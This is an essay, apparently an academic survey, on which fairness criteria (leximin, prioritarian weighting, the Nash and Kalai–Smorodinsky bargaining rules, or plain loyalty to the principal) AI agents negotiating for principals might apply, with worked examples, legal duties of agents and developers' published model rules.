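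Equal gains seem fairer here, because the size of Bob's business is no reason for him to lose every dispute about the shop. But if the figures were the incomes of two households and Ann's was too poor to buy medicine, an equal split of the gains would ignore that need, which matters most. Moulin connects the choice of criterion to whether payoffs measure needs or tastes. He prefers to place a police station where the most distant resident is as close as possible, but a swimming pool where total travel is lowest.

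Both versions also give an agent a reason to understate how much its principal benefits. Suppose two groups of equal size share a radio and like different stations. If everyone gets a payoff of 1 from hearing their own station, an egalitarian arbitrator gives each station half the time. If one group claims to get only 0.5, its station must play for two-thirds of the time to equalise the reported payoffs. Maximising the sum of payoffs instead gives an agent a reason to exaggerate how much its principal benefits.

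### Agent societies built on the rule

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, studied how software agents could make the worst-off agent as well off as possible by trading indivisible items without a central planner. Agents can't always achieve this by accepting only exchanges that narrow the gap between two agents while keeping their total the same. In the case of Bob's glass and Mary's wine, the swap that leximin favours widens the gap.

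Their solution is the "equitable deal", which raises the lowest payoff among the agents that take part. They proved that any sequence of such deals eventually reaches an allocation with the highest possible minimum payoff for the whole society. Each equitable deal moves the society up the leximin ranking, and there are finitely many allocations, so trading must stop. When it stops, no other allocation can have a higher minimum, because moving straight to that allocation would itself be an equitable deal.

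In one example, three agents start with payoffs of 0, 6 and 9.5, and the richest holds both available items. It gives one to the poorest agent, which changes the payoffs to 5, 6 and 8.5. It then gives the other to the middle agent, which changes them to 5, 6.5 and 8. The second deal doesn't raise the minimum, but the two agents involved could not know this without learning the third agent's payoff.

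The guarantee has demanding conditions. Endriss and colleagues showed that reaching the highest minimum may require a single deal among many agents at once, even when every agent's payoff can only be 0 or 1. Agents limited to two-party trades can therefore fail to reach it. Agents must also reveal their payoffs and accept losses. The richest agent in the example gave up 1.5 and got nothing back, which an agent serving only its own principal would refuse to do. Endriss and colleagues found that self-interested agents can, by contrast, reach the largest sum if they can pay one another and make deals of any size. An egalitarian society needs a rule that its members accept on joining and obey when it lowers their own payoff.

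### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi (1975) argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls agreed that this would be irrational but denied having proposed maximin for such choices.

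Harsanyi's moral examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a society has resources left over after meeting everyone's material needs. It can use them either to teach advanced mathematics to a gifted person who longs to study it, or to give a person with a severe learning disability training that would bring only a trivial improvement. The second person is worse off either way, so maximin requires the training, even if it meant that many people went without higher education.

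Harsanyi's medical example is less convincing. He says maximin would give the only dose of an antibiotic to a terminal cancer patient, who would live a few more months, rather than to an otherwise healthy patient, who would recover. But whichever patient doesn't get the dose dies at once. If immediate death counts as equally bad for both, the lowest payoffs are tied, and leximin saves the patient who would recover. The objection works only if the cancer patient counts as worse off for other reasons, such as having had a worse life.

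Rawls replied that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for a doctor choosing between patients or a university choosing between students. Harsanyi answered that the same choices arise when a country allocates medical care or schooling among hundreds of thousands of people, and asked at what number the principles of morality change. This is a good answer if Rawls's distinction is about the number of people involved. But Rawls was also separating the institutions under which people cooperate from the division of goods among people whose needs are already known, a problem that even a large hospital system may face.

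Rawls later added that a just society would rarely have to impose a huge loss on the rich for a tiny gain to the poor, because it could tax the rich instead. Suppose the options are (1, 100) and (1.01, 50). Leximin selects the second. If the richer party can transfer 0.01 to the poorer, (1.01, 99.99) becomes available, and leximin prefers it to both. Side payments offered the same remedy for the inequality of the sum. Where agents cannot make transfers, Harsanyi's objection still applies, and Rawls's replies defend his theory of justice but not leximin as a rule for individual deals.

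### Extra weight without absolute priority

Prioritarians take a middle position. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. One way to express this is to add up a function of the payoffs that rises ever more slowly. Moulin shows that three conditions, together with continuity, narrow the choice to a single family of such rules:

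- Indifferent parties do not affect the ranking.
- Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number does not affect it either.
- Moving payoff from a better-off party to a worse-off one, without widening the gap or changing the total, never makes things worse.

The family runs from the sum at one end, through the product, towards leximin at the other.

| Quantity to maximise | Both play B: (4,1) | Both play S: (2,2) | Choice |
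|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 5 | 4 | B |
| Sum of square roots | 3 | 2.83 | B |
| Sum of logarithms (same ranking as the product) | 1.39 | 1.39 | tie |
| Minus the sum of 1/payoff | −1.25 | −1 | S |
| Minus the sum of 1/payoff² | −1.06 | −0.5 | S |

Even the last of these rules does not give the worst-off absolute priority. Suppose the worst-off party can rise from 1 to 1.01 only if others fall from 100 to 50. The rule accepts the change only if there are at most 65 losers, whereas leximin accepts it however many there are.

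Prioritarianism has a drawback that follows from Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two principals can each have 1.9 for certain, or take a joint gamble with an even chance of (4,4) or (0,0). Both prefer the gamble, which is worth 2 to each of them. But the sum of square roots is about 2.76 for the certain outcome and averages only 2 for the gamble, so a rule that maximises the average of that sum picks the certain outcome against both principals' preferences. Applying the square root to each principal's expected payoff avoids this, but the social ranking then no longer follows expected utility theory. A prioritarian must also decide how much extra weight the worse-off should get. In the running example, any rule in the family that gives them less priority than the product does selects B, and any rule that gives them more selects S.

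## The Nash bargaining view: maximise the product of gains

The mathematician John Nash derived the rule of maximising the product of gains without assuming anything about the worse-off. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should each expect to get from a chance to cooperate, if they are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each places a numerical value on every item, and they keep what they have if they fail to agree. The product of gains is largest when Bill gives Jack everything but the box and Jack gives Bill everything but the hat, so that Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Maximising the sum would leave the ball with Bill, who values it at 2 while Jack values it at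 1, and the gains would be 14 and 4. The egalitarian criterion would change the first deal by letting Jack keep the knife with a probability of 7/8, so that each has an expected gain of 6.75.

### Nash's four axioms

Nash reduced a bargaining problem to a set of available payoff profiles, including lotteries, and a disagreement point. He then stated conditions that the selected profile should meet:

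- **Pareto-optimality.** No available profile is better for both parties.
- **Symmetry.** If the problem is the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit or the zero point of one party's payoffs does not change the selected outcome.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options that the rule did not select does not change the selection.

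Scale invariance follows from Nash's use of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, since multiplying one party's utilities by 4 does not change how that party ranks lotteries. If Jack's utilities were multiplied by 4, maximising the product would still select the same deal, but maximising the sum would now give Jack the knife, which would be worth 8 to him and 6 to Bill. Maximising the product therefore does not require comparing the size of one party's gain with another's, which matters in practice if nobody can justify such comparisons.

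Nash defended the independence condition by arguing that if two people would agree on a certain bargain from a list, they should also be willing to remove other bargains from the list beforehand, and that doing so should not change which one they choose.

### Why only the product satisfies them

In the running example, the fair coin, (3, 1.5), has the largest product of gains, and three of the axioms are enough to select it. If we divide principal 1's payoffs by 3 and principal 2's by 1.5, B becomes (4/3, 2/3), S becomes (2/3, 4/3) and the coin becomes (1, 1). The rescaled problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto-optimality select (1, 1). By scale invariance, the solution to the original problem is then (3, 1.5).

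Most problems do not become symmetric when rescaled, and for these Nash used the independence condition:

1. Find the profile with the largest product of gains, and rescale so that it becomes (1,1) and the disagreement point becomes (0,0).
2. No available profile can now have gains that add up to more than 2. Suppose (1.5, 0.6) were available, with a total of 2.1. A lottery with a 10 per cent chance of it and a 90 per cent chance of (1,1) would give (1.05, 0.96). The product would be 1.008, although 1 was supposed to be the largest.
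3. Add imaginary options until the set is symmetric, without letting any total exceed 2. In this larger problem, (1,1) is the only profile that is both Pareto-optimal and equal, so the axioms select it.
4. Remove the imaginary options. Since (1,1) is still available, the independence condition says that it remains the choice.

The proof shows that anyone who rejects the product must reject at least one axiom. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that dropping symmetry leaves a family of weighted products, in which each party's gain has an exponent representing that party's bargaining power.

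### Alternating offers

The axioms describe the result of bargaining but not the offers and refusals that lead to it. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the parties take turns proposing an agreement, and each refusal causes a delay that makes any later agreement worth less.

Suppose the two agents in the running example bargain in this way over the probability of playing B, and each round of delay cuts the value of an agreement by 10 per cent. An agent accepts a proposal if it is worth at least as much as waiting one round and making its own. Agent 1 therefore offers principal 2 exactly 90 per cent of what principal 2 would get from agent 2's proposal, and agent 2 does the same for principal 1. Only one pair of proposals meets both conditions. Agent 1 would propose (3.16, 1.42) and agent 2 would propose (2.84, 1.58), and whichever agent moves second accepts at once. If each round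 of delay cuts the value by only 1 per cent, the proposals are about (3.02, 1.49) and (2.98, 1.51).

As delays shrink, both proposals approach the fair coin because they have the same product of gains and lie on opposite sides of the largest product. Their products are equal because agent 1's proposal gives principal 2 only 0.9 times what agent 2's would, but gives principal 1 more by a factor of 1/0.9.

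Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved the general result for two versions of the game. In one, the parties settle because they are impatient, and in the other because each refusal risks ending the talks. Each version has a single equilibrium in which the strategies remain best replies at every stage, and its outcome approaches the Nash solution as the impatience or risk becomes negligible. Nakayama (1988), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization*, listed further derivations and added one in which each party makes a single decision based on its beliefs about the other.

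These results support the product as a forecast of what self-interested bargainers would do. They give weaker support for it as a standard of fairness, because the bargaining they describe also rewards qualities, such as patience, that have little to do with fairness. If two parties are dividing a sum of money, and each round of delay reduces its value by 1 per cent for one and 2 per cent for the other, the more patient party gets about two-thirds when it makes the first offer. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will do and using it to recommend an outcome to them, as an arbitrator would.

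### Between the sum and the minimum

Step 2 of Nash's proof also implies that every such bargaining problem has weights under which the Nash solution is both utilitarian and egalitarian, because the gains at (1,1) are equal and no other profile has a larger total. In the running example, the weights are 1 for principal 1 and 2 for principal 2. The coin gives each principal a weighted gain of 3, and the total of 6 is the largest available. B and S also total 6, but each gives one principal a weighted gain of only 2.

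The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed interpreting such weights as a rate of exchange between the parties' payoffs, determined by the bargaining problem. Someone who favours equal weights on moral grounds has little reason to accept that rate. Principal 2 gets twice the weight here only because, along the line from B to S, principal 1 loses two units for each unit principal 2 gains. If the options changed, the weights would change too, even though neither principal had become more important.

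The product is also intermediate in a more literal sense. The family that Moulin derives can be written with a single number, α, which Moore and colleagues describe as the degree of inequality aversion. If g₁ and g₂ are the two gains, the rule maximises

(g₁^(1−α) + g₂^(1−α)) / (1 − α).

The sum is the case α = 0, the product is the limit as α approaches 1, and leximin is the limit as α grows. Applying the formula to expected payoffs in the running example gives a gradual shift from B to S.

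| α | Chance of playing B | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 100% | (4, 1) |
| 0.5 | 100% | (4, 1) |
| 0.75 | 67% | (3.35, 1.33) |
| 1 (product) | 50% | (3, 1.5) |
| 2 | 24% | (2.49, 1.76) |
| 10 | 5% | (2.09, 1.95) |
| no limit (leximin) | 0% | (2, 2) |

Scale invariance distinguishes the product (α = 1) from the other rules. If we double all of principal 2's payoffs, B, S and every lottery over them have the same sum, and every other rule in the table selects the fair coin. Only the product selects the same outcome before and after the doubling. Being in the middle is a weak argument for the product, since α = 0.75 and α = 2 are in the middle too.

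### What the parties could agree to

Moore and colleagues call maximising the product of gains "contractualist" because it is a way of finding an agreement. In their experiments, people strongly preferred its results to those of maximising the sum. If any party gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule never leaves a party at its disagreement payoff when everyone could gain.

The product can also be read as a comparison of how much risk of breakdown each party would accept to get its way. Suppose agent 2 proposes S and agent 1 holds out for B. Holding out is worthwhile for principal 1 if the chance of breakdown is below 1/2, because a 1/2 chance of getting 4 is worth the same as the 2 it would get from S. If agent 1 proposes B and agent 2 holds out for S, principal 2's limit is also 1/2, by the same reasoning with gains of 2 and 1. The limits are equal because B and S have the same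 product. If the choice is between B and the fair coin, principal 1 would accept a risk of up to 1/4 to get 4 instead of 3, while principal 2 would accept up to 1/3 to get 1.5 instead of 1. Principal 2, who prefers the coin, would accept the greater risk, and the coin has the larger product.

This measure needs no comparison of one party's payoffs with the other's, because each party's willingness to take risks depends only on its own payoffs. But it puts cautious parties at a disadvantage. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European imports. The Union wants a low tariff, while the candidate wants a high one. If each side's payoff changes linearly with the tariff, the Nash solution is 1/2. If the candidate becomes risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the solution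 falls to 1/3. The lower tariff is a reasonable forecast, since a party that dreads a breakdown will probably settle for less. It is harder to defend as fair when the party is cautious because it is poor and needs a deal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) uses "contractarian" for theories built on Nash bargaining, in which parties with partly opposed interests look for terms that each could accept to their own advantage. It reserves "contractualist" for theories, including those of Rawls and Harsanyi, in which an unbiased person could make the choice alone. Under this usage, calling the product of gains "contractualist" would wrongly group it with Rawls's theory. The philosophers Ryan Muldoon and Michael Moehler have used theories built on Nash bargaining to look for rules under which people with very different values could live together. Such theories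 require less moral agreement than Rawls's, but they take the parties' circumstances as they are.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed of Nash's axioms, because an option that nobody selects can still affect what a party may reasonably hope for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a form of monotonicity and proved that the resulting four axioms also lead to a single rule, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Their monotonicity axiom applies when new options leave party 1's largest possible gain unchanged and do not reduce the most that party 2 could get alongside any given payoff for party 1. In that case, party 2 must not end up with less.

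The Nash solution violates this condition. Suppose two firms get nothing if they disagree and can choose among three deals, (100,0), (75,75) and (0,100), or any lottery over them. Both rules select (75,75). Then a fourth deal, (100,70), becomes available.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (75, 75) | (100, 70) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (75, 75) | (76.9, 76.9) |

Each firm's maximum gain is still 100, and for any given payoff to firm 1, firm 2 can now get at least as much as before. Yet the Nash solution lowers firm 2's payoff from 75 to 70. The other rule uses a lottery between (100,70) and (0,100) to raise both payoffs equally. Firm 2 has good reason to resent the Nash outcome, but avoiding it takes 23.1 from firm 1 to give firm 2 only 6.9 more.

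The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also has awkward cases. If two firms divide $100, both this rule and the Nash solution give each firm $50. Suppose a regulator then forbids firm 1 to take more than $50. The even split is still legal, and the Nash solution keeps it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule divides the money in proportion to the most each firm could gain, which is now $50 for firm 1 and $100 for firm 2, so they get about $33 and $67. Firm 1 loses a third of its share because of a limit it was not exceeding.

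The rule can also leave a party worse off when the options improve. In Moulin's example of Jones and Smith, it cuts Smith's payoff from 8 to 6, as maximising the product does, because the delivery of more goods doubles the most that Jones could gain. The egalitarian solution avoids this, but it is not scale invariant.

| Condition | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
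| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes |
| Monotonicity when the other party's best possible gain is unchanged | no | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity whenever options are added | no | no | yes |

The two scale-invariant rules agree in the running example because a fair coin toss between the two parties' favourite outcomes is Pareto-optimal there. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* discusses midpoint domination, the requirement that each party get at least as much as it would from that coin toss. Both rules meet this requirement, and no other option in the running example can, so both choose the coin toss.

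### Two musicians and a threat

All three rules in the table measure gains from the disagreement point, so a party can do better by making disagreement worse for the other side. The best-known example comes from Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet in adjoining flats, and each can hear the other. They want a fair way to divide the evenings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the payoffs lists Luke's first.

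| | Matthew is silent | Matthew plays |
|---|---|---|
| Luke is silent | (1/6, 0) | (1/2, 1) |
| Luke plays | (1, 2/9) | (0, 1/9) |

Each man most prefers to play alone, but they rank the two bad outcomes differently. Luke prefers silence to both instruments at once, while Matthew prefers the noise. If talks fail and both play every evening, only Luke gets his worst payoff.

Braithwaite recommended 26 evenings for Matthew to every 17 for Luke. Unlike Nash's method, his needed a common unit for the two men's payoffs, because it extended a scheme by Howard Raiffa that compares their relative advantage (Suppes, 1958). Braithwaite derived the unit from the geometry of the problem. In his review of the book, Suppes doubted that the two bachelors would find this a reason to accept the arbitrator's advice.

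The product favours Matthew much more strongly. If Luke plays alone on a share q of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest, their payoffs are 1/2 + q/2 and 1 − 7q/9. With the noise as the disagreement point, the product of their gains is proportional to (1 + q)(8 − 7q), which is largest when q is 1/14. Luke would then play on about three evenings out of 43. This is partly because listening to Matthew in peace already raises Luke's payoff from 0 to 1/2, which enters the product as a large gain for Luke. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, with the same disagreement point, would give Luke 4/11 of the evenings, or about 16 out of 43, so the lopsided result depends on the product as well as on the threat.

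Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that even Braithwaite's milder division gives Matthew more evenings purely because he prefers the noise to silence, and that the advantage would pass to Luke if their tastes were reversed. He then imagined Matthew as a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke as a violinist. Matthew gets his best payoff with or without an agreement, so any deal that limits his drumming makes him worse off, and he may drum whenever he likes. Rawls concluded: "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness."

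Rawls did not deny that the theory might describe how amoral egoists behave. He argued, as he later did with the original position, that people must accept a principle of fairness before they know which case they will face. He repeated the objection in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001). Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025) quotes passages in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate bargaining advantages that accumulate over time, and in which he measures mutual benefit from an equal division instead of from people's present holdings.

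Matthew would gain from any division of the evenings, including an equal split, because every division gives him at least 2/9 instead of 1/9. Luke would get at least 1/2 instead of 0. A defender of the product could still argue that Matthew has to agree to the arrangement, and that ignoring his bargaining position would give him a reason to walk away. He might hold out for more than an equal split, as parties to any bargaining problem can, but his consent does not require 13 evenings out of every 14.

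### Choosing another disagreement point

Nash's theorem takes the disagreement point as given, so one can change that point and still maximise the product of gains. His 1950 paper covered only situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. This is true of Bill and Jack, who each keep their own goods if either refuses, but not of Luke and Matthew, who can each make noise whether or not the other agrees.

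The arbitrator could instead start from silence, on the ground that neither man may impose noise on the other. Another option is to start from what each man can guarantee himself whatever the other does, as the lecture notes *Bargaining* do when turning a game into a bargaining problem. Luke can guarantee an average of 3/8 by staying silent on a random three-quarters of evenings, and Matthew can guarantee an average of 1/5 by staying silent on a random four-fifths. The arbitrator could also start from equal division, as Rawls did, and have the men take turns.

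| Disagreement point | Luke's share of evenings | Luke's payoff | Matthew's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | 7% | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Neither plays | 31% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| What each can guarantee | 39% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Taking turns | 50% | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The rule of maximising the product is the same in every row, but Luke's share ranges from 7 to 50 per cent. In the last row, maximising the product changes nothing, because taking turns is already Pareto-optimal and leaves no further gains to divide. Moehler's version of the theory keeps the product but guarantees everyone a minimum. If the minimum were a third of the evenings and the disagreement point were the noise, Luke would get exactly a third, so the minimum would determine his share. In each case, much of the answer depends on a moral judgement about the starting point, and that judgement cannot be derived from the four axioms.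 For a forecast, the choice of disagreement point is a factual question, and Binmore and colleagues stress that their result holds only with the proper one.

Dropping the disagreement point does not guarantee Luke a better result. With the payoffs above, the sum is largest when Matthew plays every evening, because each evening transferred to Luke raises his payoff by 1/2 and lowers Matthew's by 7/9.

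An agent can gain by moving the disagreement point. In the running example, the Nash solution gives principal 1 an expected payoff of 3 + d₁/2 − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs, as long as this lies between 2 and 4.

| Disagreement point | Nash solution | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 1.5) | a mismatch harms neither principal |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | principal 2 has an alternative worth 1 |
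| (0, −1) | (4, 1) | agent 1 can make a breakdown cost principal 2 one unit |
| (−1, −1) | (3.5, 1.25) | the same threat also costs principal 1 one unit |

The last row shows that a threat can benefit the agent making it even when carrying it out would hurt both sides equally. Agent 1 doesn't have to carry out the threat if the two agree, as long as agent 2 believes that it would if they didn't. So if a developer expects other agents to apply the Nash criterion relative to what would actually happen if bargaining failed, it has a reason to give its own agent credible ways of doing harm.

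This reason disappears if we fix the disagreement point in advance at what each principal would have had if the agents had never met. In the running example, that point is (0,0), and the answer is the fair coin whatever either agent threatens. Fixing the point is easy for a buyer and a seller who can each walk away, but harder for two firms whose agents already share a crowded communication channel. As with Luke and Matthew, somebody has to decide whether the starting point is interference, silence or equal use.

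## The view that an agent should serve its principal and apply no impartial criterion

Every criterion described so far requires an agent to weigh its principal's payoff against someone else's, which clients don't expect of a lawyer or a broker. On a simpler view, a deployed agent should get as much as it can for its principal, within the limits of honesty and law, and leave fairness to legislatures, courts and markets. In the running example, agent 1 would press for B and agent 2 for S, without either evaluating which outcome is best overall.

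### The duty of loyalty

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law, requires human agents to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. They may not act for the other side without the principal's consent. Similarly, the regulator of American stockbrokers requires them to use reasonable diligence to get the customer as good a price as market conditions allow. A broker who paid more because the seller seemed to need the money would break that rule.

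A lawyer's loyalty to a client has limits. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to the other side or to help a client commit fraud. But lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts that would help the other side, and by convention they may overstate what their client would insist on in a settlement.

The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent owes no legal duty of its own, although the contracts it makes can bind its principal. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for disloyalty (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If Kolt is right, a principal has to rely mainly on how the developer trained the agent.

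### Why giving away gains looks like failure

Suppose the agent selling the broken bicycle in Anthropic's market could have got $65 but settled for $38 because the buyer seemed short of money. It would have given away $27 that belonged to its principal. A generous seller can tell the agent to ask for less, but the agent has no money of its own to give. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found that some models offer the other side most of the money they are dividing, and consider such models poor delegates for profit-maximising firms.

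An agent is also badly placed to judge what is fair. It knows its own principal's aims much better than the other side's, and it sees only one deal, not what else the two parties have. If it made concessions to parties who were in hardship, other agents would have a reason to plead hardship. Two advocates who each argue for their own side at least make clear what each side wants.

Institutions have more information and can apply one rule to everyone. Rawls's separation of the basic structure from individual contracts supports this division of labour, and so does an economic argument. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income*, argued that legal rules favouring the poor discourage people from earning more, just as a tax does, and also distort the behaviour the rules are meant to regulate. Agents that gave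 poorer customers better prices would have similar effects. Customers would gain less from a higher income, and sellers would have a reason to avoid poorer customers. The argument depends on governments actually using taxes to redistribute.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's published rules for its general-access Claude models come close to the lawyer's position. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should also give weight to other people's interests, but it does not act for them. In one example, Claude negotiates with a party that has its own AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" "without representing their interests in the negotiation". It should be courteous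 to the other agent if that agent is courteous, but it need not follow the agent's instructions and may treat the agent with suspicion if the agent acts with ill intent.

This passage limits how Claude may bargain and leaves open how much it should try to win. It may also be stricter than the lawyers' convention. An agent that took honesty literally couldn't say that its principal won't go below $60 when the principal would accept $40, although it could still decline to name a limit. Askell and colleagues also rank being ethical above being helpful when the two conflict, so loyalty to a principal doesn't excuse serious wrongdoing.

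OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In a version it has since replaced, OpenAI (2025) called the assistant "a tool designed to empower users and developers". Models were to honour users' requests unless these conflicted with instructions of higher authority. The rules that nobody could override were mostly prohibitions, for example on causing physical harm or breaking the law. These prohibitions protect the other party to a deal from harm but don't entitle it to a share of the gains.

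The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant professional norms. These could conflict in a negotiation, because a professional negotiator's norms include loyalty to the client.

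In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage that bears more directly on impartial criteria. OpenAI warns in it that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". An agent that gave up its principal's gains to satisfy a welfare criterion of its own would be doing something similar on a small scale. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI cut back a section on loving humanity, which he thinks was a mistake, and that users can now override the rule on controlling side effects.

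### When institutions do not correct the result

Leaving fairness to institutions works only if institutions exist to provide it. The philosopher David Luban argued in *The Adversary System Excuse* (1983) that the adversary system excuses the harm lawyers do to others only to the extent that the system itself is justified. A court has a judge and rules of evidence, and usually a lawyer on each side. Two software agents negotiating a price may have none of these, and one may run on a much stronger model. Competition can protect the weaker side if that side can easily deal with someone else, but a small supplier with one large customer cannot.

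Loyalty to a client can cause serious harm even in court. In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a young man sued over injuries from a car crash. The defendants' doctor found that he had a life-threatening aneurysm, which his own doctors had missed. The defence lawyers settled the case for $6,500 without telling him about it. In 1962 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a decision to cancel the settlement, partly because he had been a minor, but accepted that the lawyers may have had no duty to tell him. The American Bar Association's model rules now permit a lawyer to reveal a client's information to prevent a death, but do not require it.

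An agent that was considerate towards the other party would presumably have told him. Telling him would also have raised the cost of settling. Consideration can therefore cost a principal money even when the agent doesn't represent the other party's interests.

### When two loyal agents both lose

Advocacy can also fail to serve the principal. Suppose each developer in the running example can build either an insistent agent, which holds out for its principal's favourite outcome, or a flexible one. Two flexible agents use the fair coin, and a flexible agent gives way to an insistent one.

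| | Agent 2 insists on S | Agent 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insists on B | (0,0) | (4,1) |
| Agent 1 is flexible | (2,2) | (3,1.5) |

A principal does better with an insistent agent against a flexible one, and with a flexible agent against an insistent one. If the developers choose independently, without knowing each other's choice, then in one equilibrium each builds an insistent agent with probability 1/3. The talks then fail one time in nine, and the expected payoffs are about (2.67, 1.33), worse for both principals than the fair coin. In the other two equilibria, one developer always builds an insistent agent and the other always builds a flexible one.

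Defenders of advocacy can rightly reply that an agent who wrecks a good deal is a bad advocate. But each principal is still tempted to use an insistent agent, because it gains from one whenever the other side is flexible. The parties therefore need a way to commit to cooperating. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that lawyers can provide one. A client who hires a lawyer known for cooperating shows the other side that they intend to cooperate, and the lawyer would risk that reputation by cheating. In "collaborative" divorce cases, both lawyers agree in advance to withdraw if the couple goes to court, so each client would lose their lawyer if negotiations broke down.

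A company that supplies both agents has a further reason to discourage insistence. Claude represented all 69 employees in Anthropic's market, so tougher bargaining could not have made all of them win. If a company's users are on each side of such deals equally often, they do best on average with agents that produce the largest total, as in the running example when the agents changed roles. A rival company could still attract customers by offering a tougher agent.

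### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interest favours a disposition to cooperate fairly. He contrasted a "straightforward maximiser", which always takes the action that best serves its own interests at the time, with a "constrained maximiser", which keeps to fair terms with anyone it expects to do the same and otherwise acts in its own interest.

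The payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 and 0 if only one defects) show when the second disposition does better. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and suppose players meet at random. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other with probability p and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind with probability q, and is then exploited. The expected payoffs are:

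- Constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximiser does better if p/q is greater than (1 + 3r)/(2r). If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers do better once they make up more than a fifth of the population.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser's payoff | Straightforward maximiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 1.08 |
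| 20% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 2.42 | 1.72 |

Much depends on how easily others can tell what kind of agent they are dealing with. If p were only twice q, the straightforward maximiser would do better in any mixed population. Publishing an agent's rules helps, but other parties also need to know that the agent follows them. Askell and colleagues concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

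Gauthier also specified which terms are fair. He measured each party's concession as the fraction of its largest possible gain that it gives up, and favoured the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. With two parties, this gives the same answer as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which picks the fair coin in the running example. He measured gains from a starting point that excludes advantages one party got by making the other worse off, so threats of the kind Rawls objected to don't count. A constrained maximiser turns down terms much worse than the fair ones, because a party known to accept anything better than nothing will attract bad offers.

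Critics, including the philosopher Derek Parfit, replied that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. For example, keeping a bargain may bring no further benefit once the other side has done its part. This objection has less force for software, because a developer can choose the disposition before the agent meets anyone. A more serious limit is that Gauthier's argument gives no reason to be fair to parties too weak to offer anything in return. It also rests entirely on the benefit to the party with the disposition, so it doesn't refute the duty of loyalty. It gives a loyal developer a reason to build agents that accept fair terms from others who will do the same.

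### Advocate, mediator and allocator

The analogy with lawyers applies only to agents that represent one side. Some agents instead help parties reach an agreement, and others decide what each party gets.

| Role | What the agent does | Example | Use of a welfare criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Bargains for one party | Buying parts for a manufacturer | A guide to what the other side will accept |
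| Mediator | Proposes terms that the parties may refuse | Suggesting a settlement to two neighbours | A constraint on its proposals |
| Allocator | Decides the division itself | Assigning a city's public housing | The objective |

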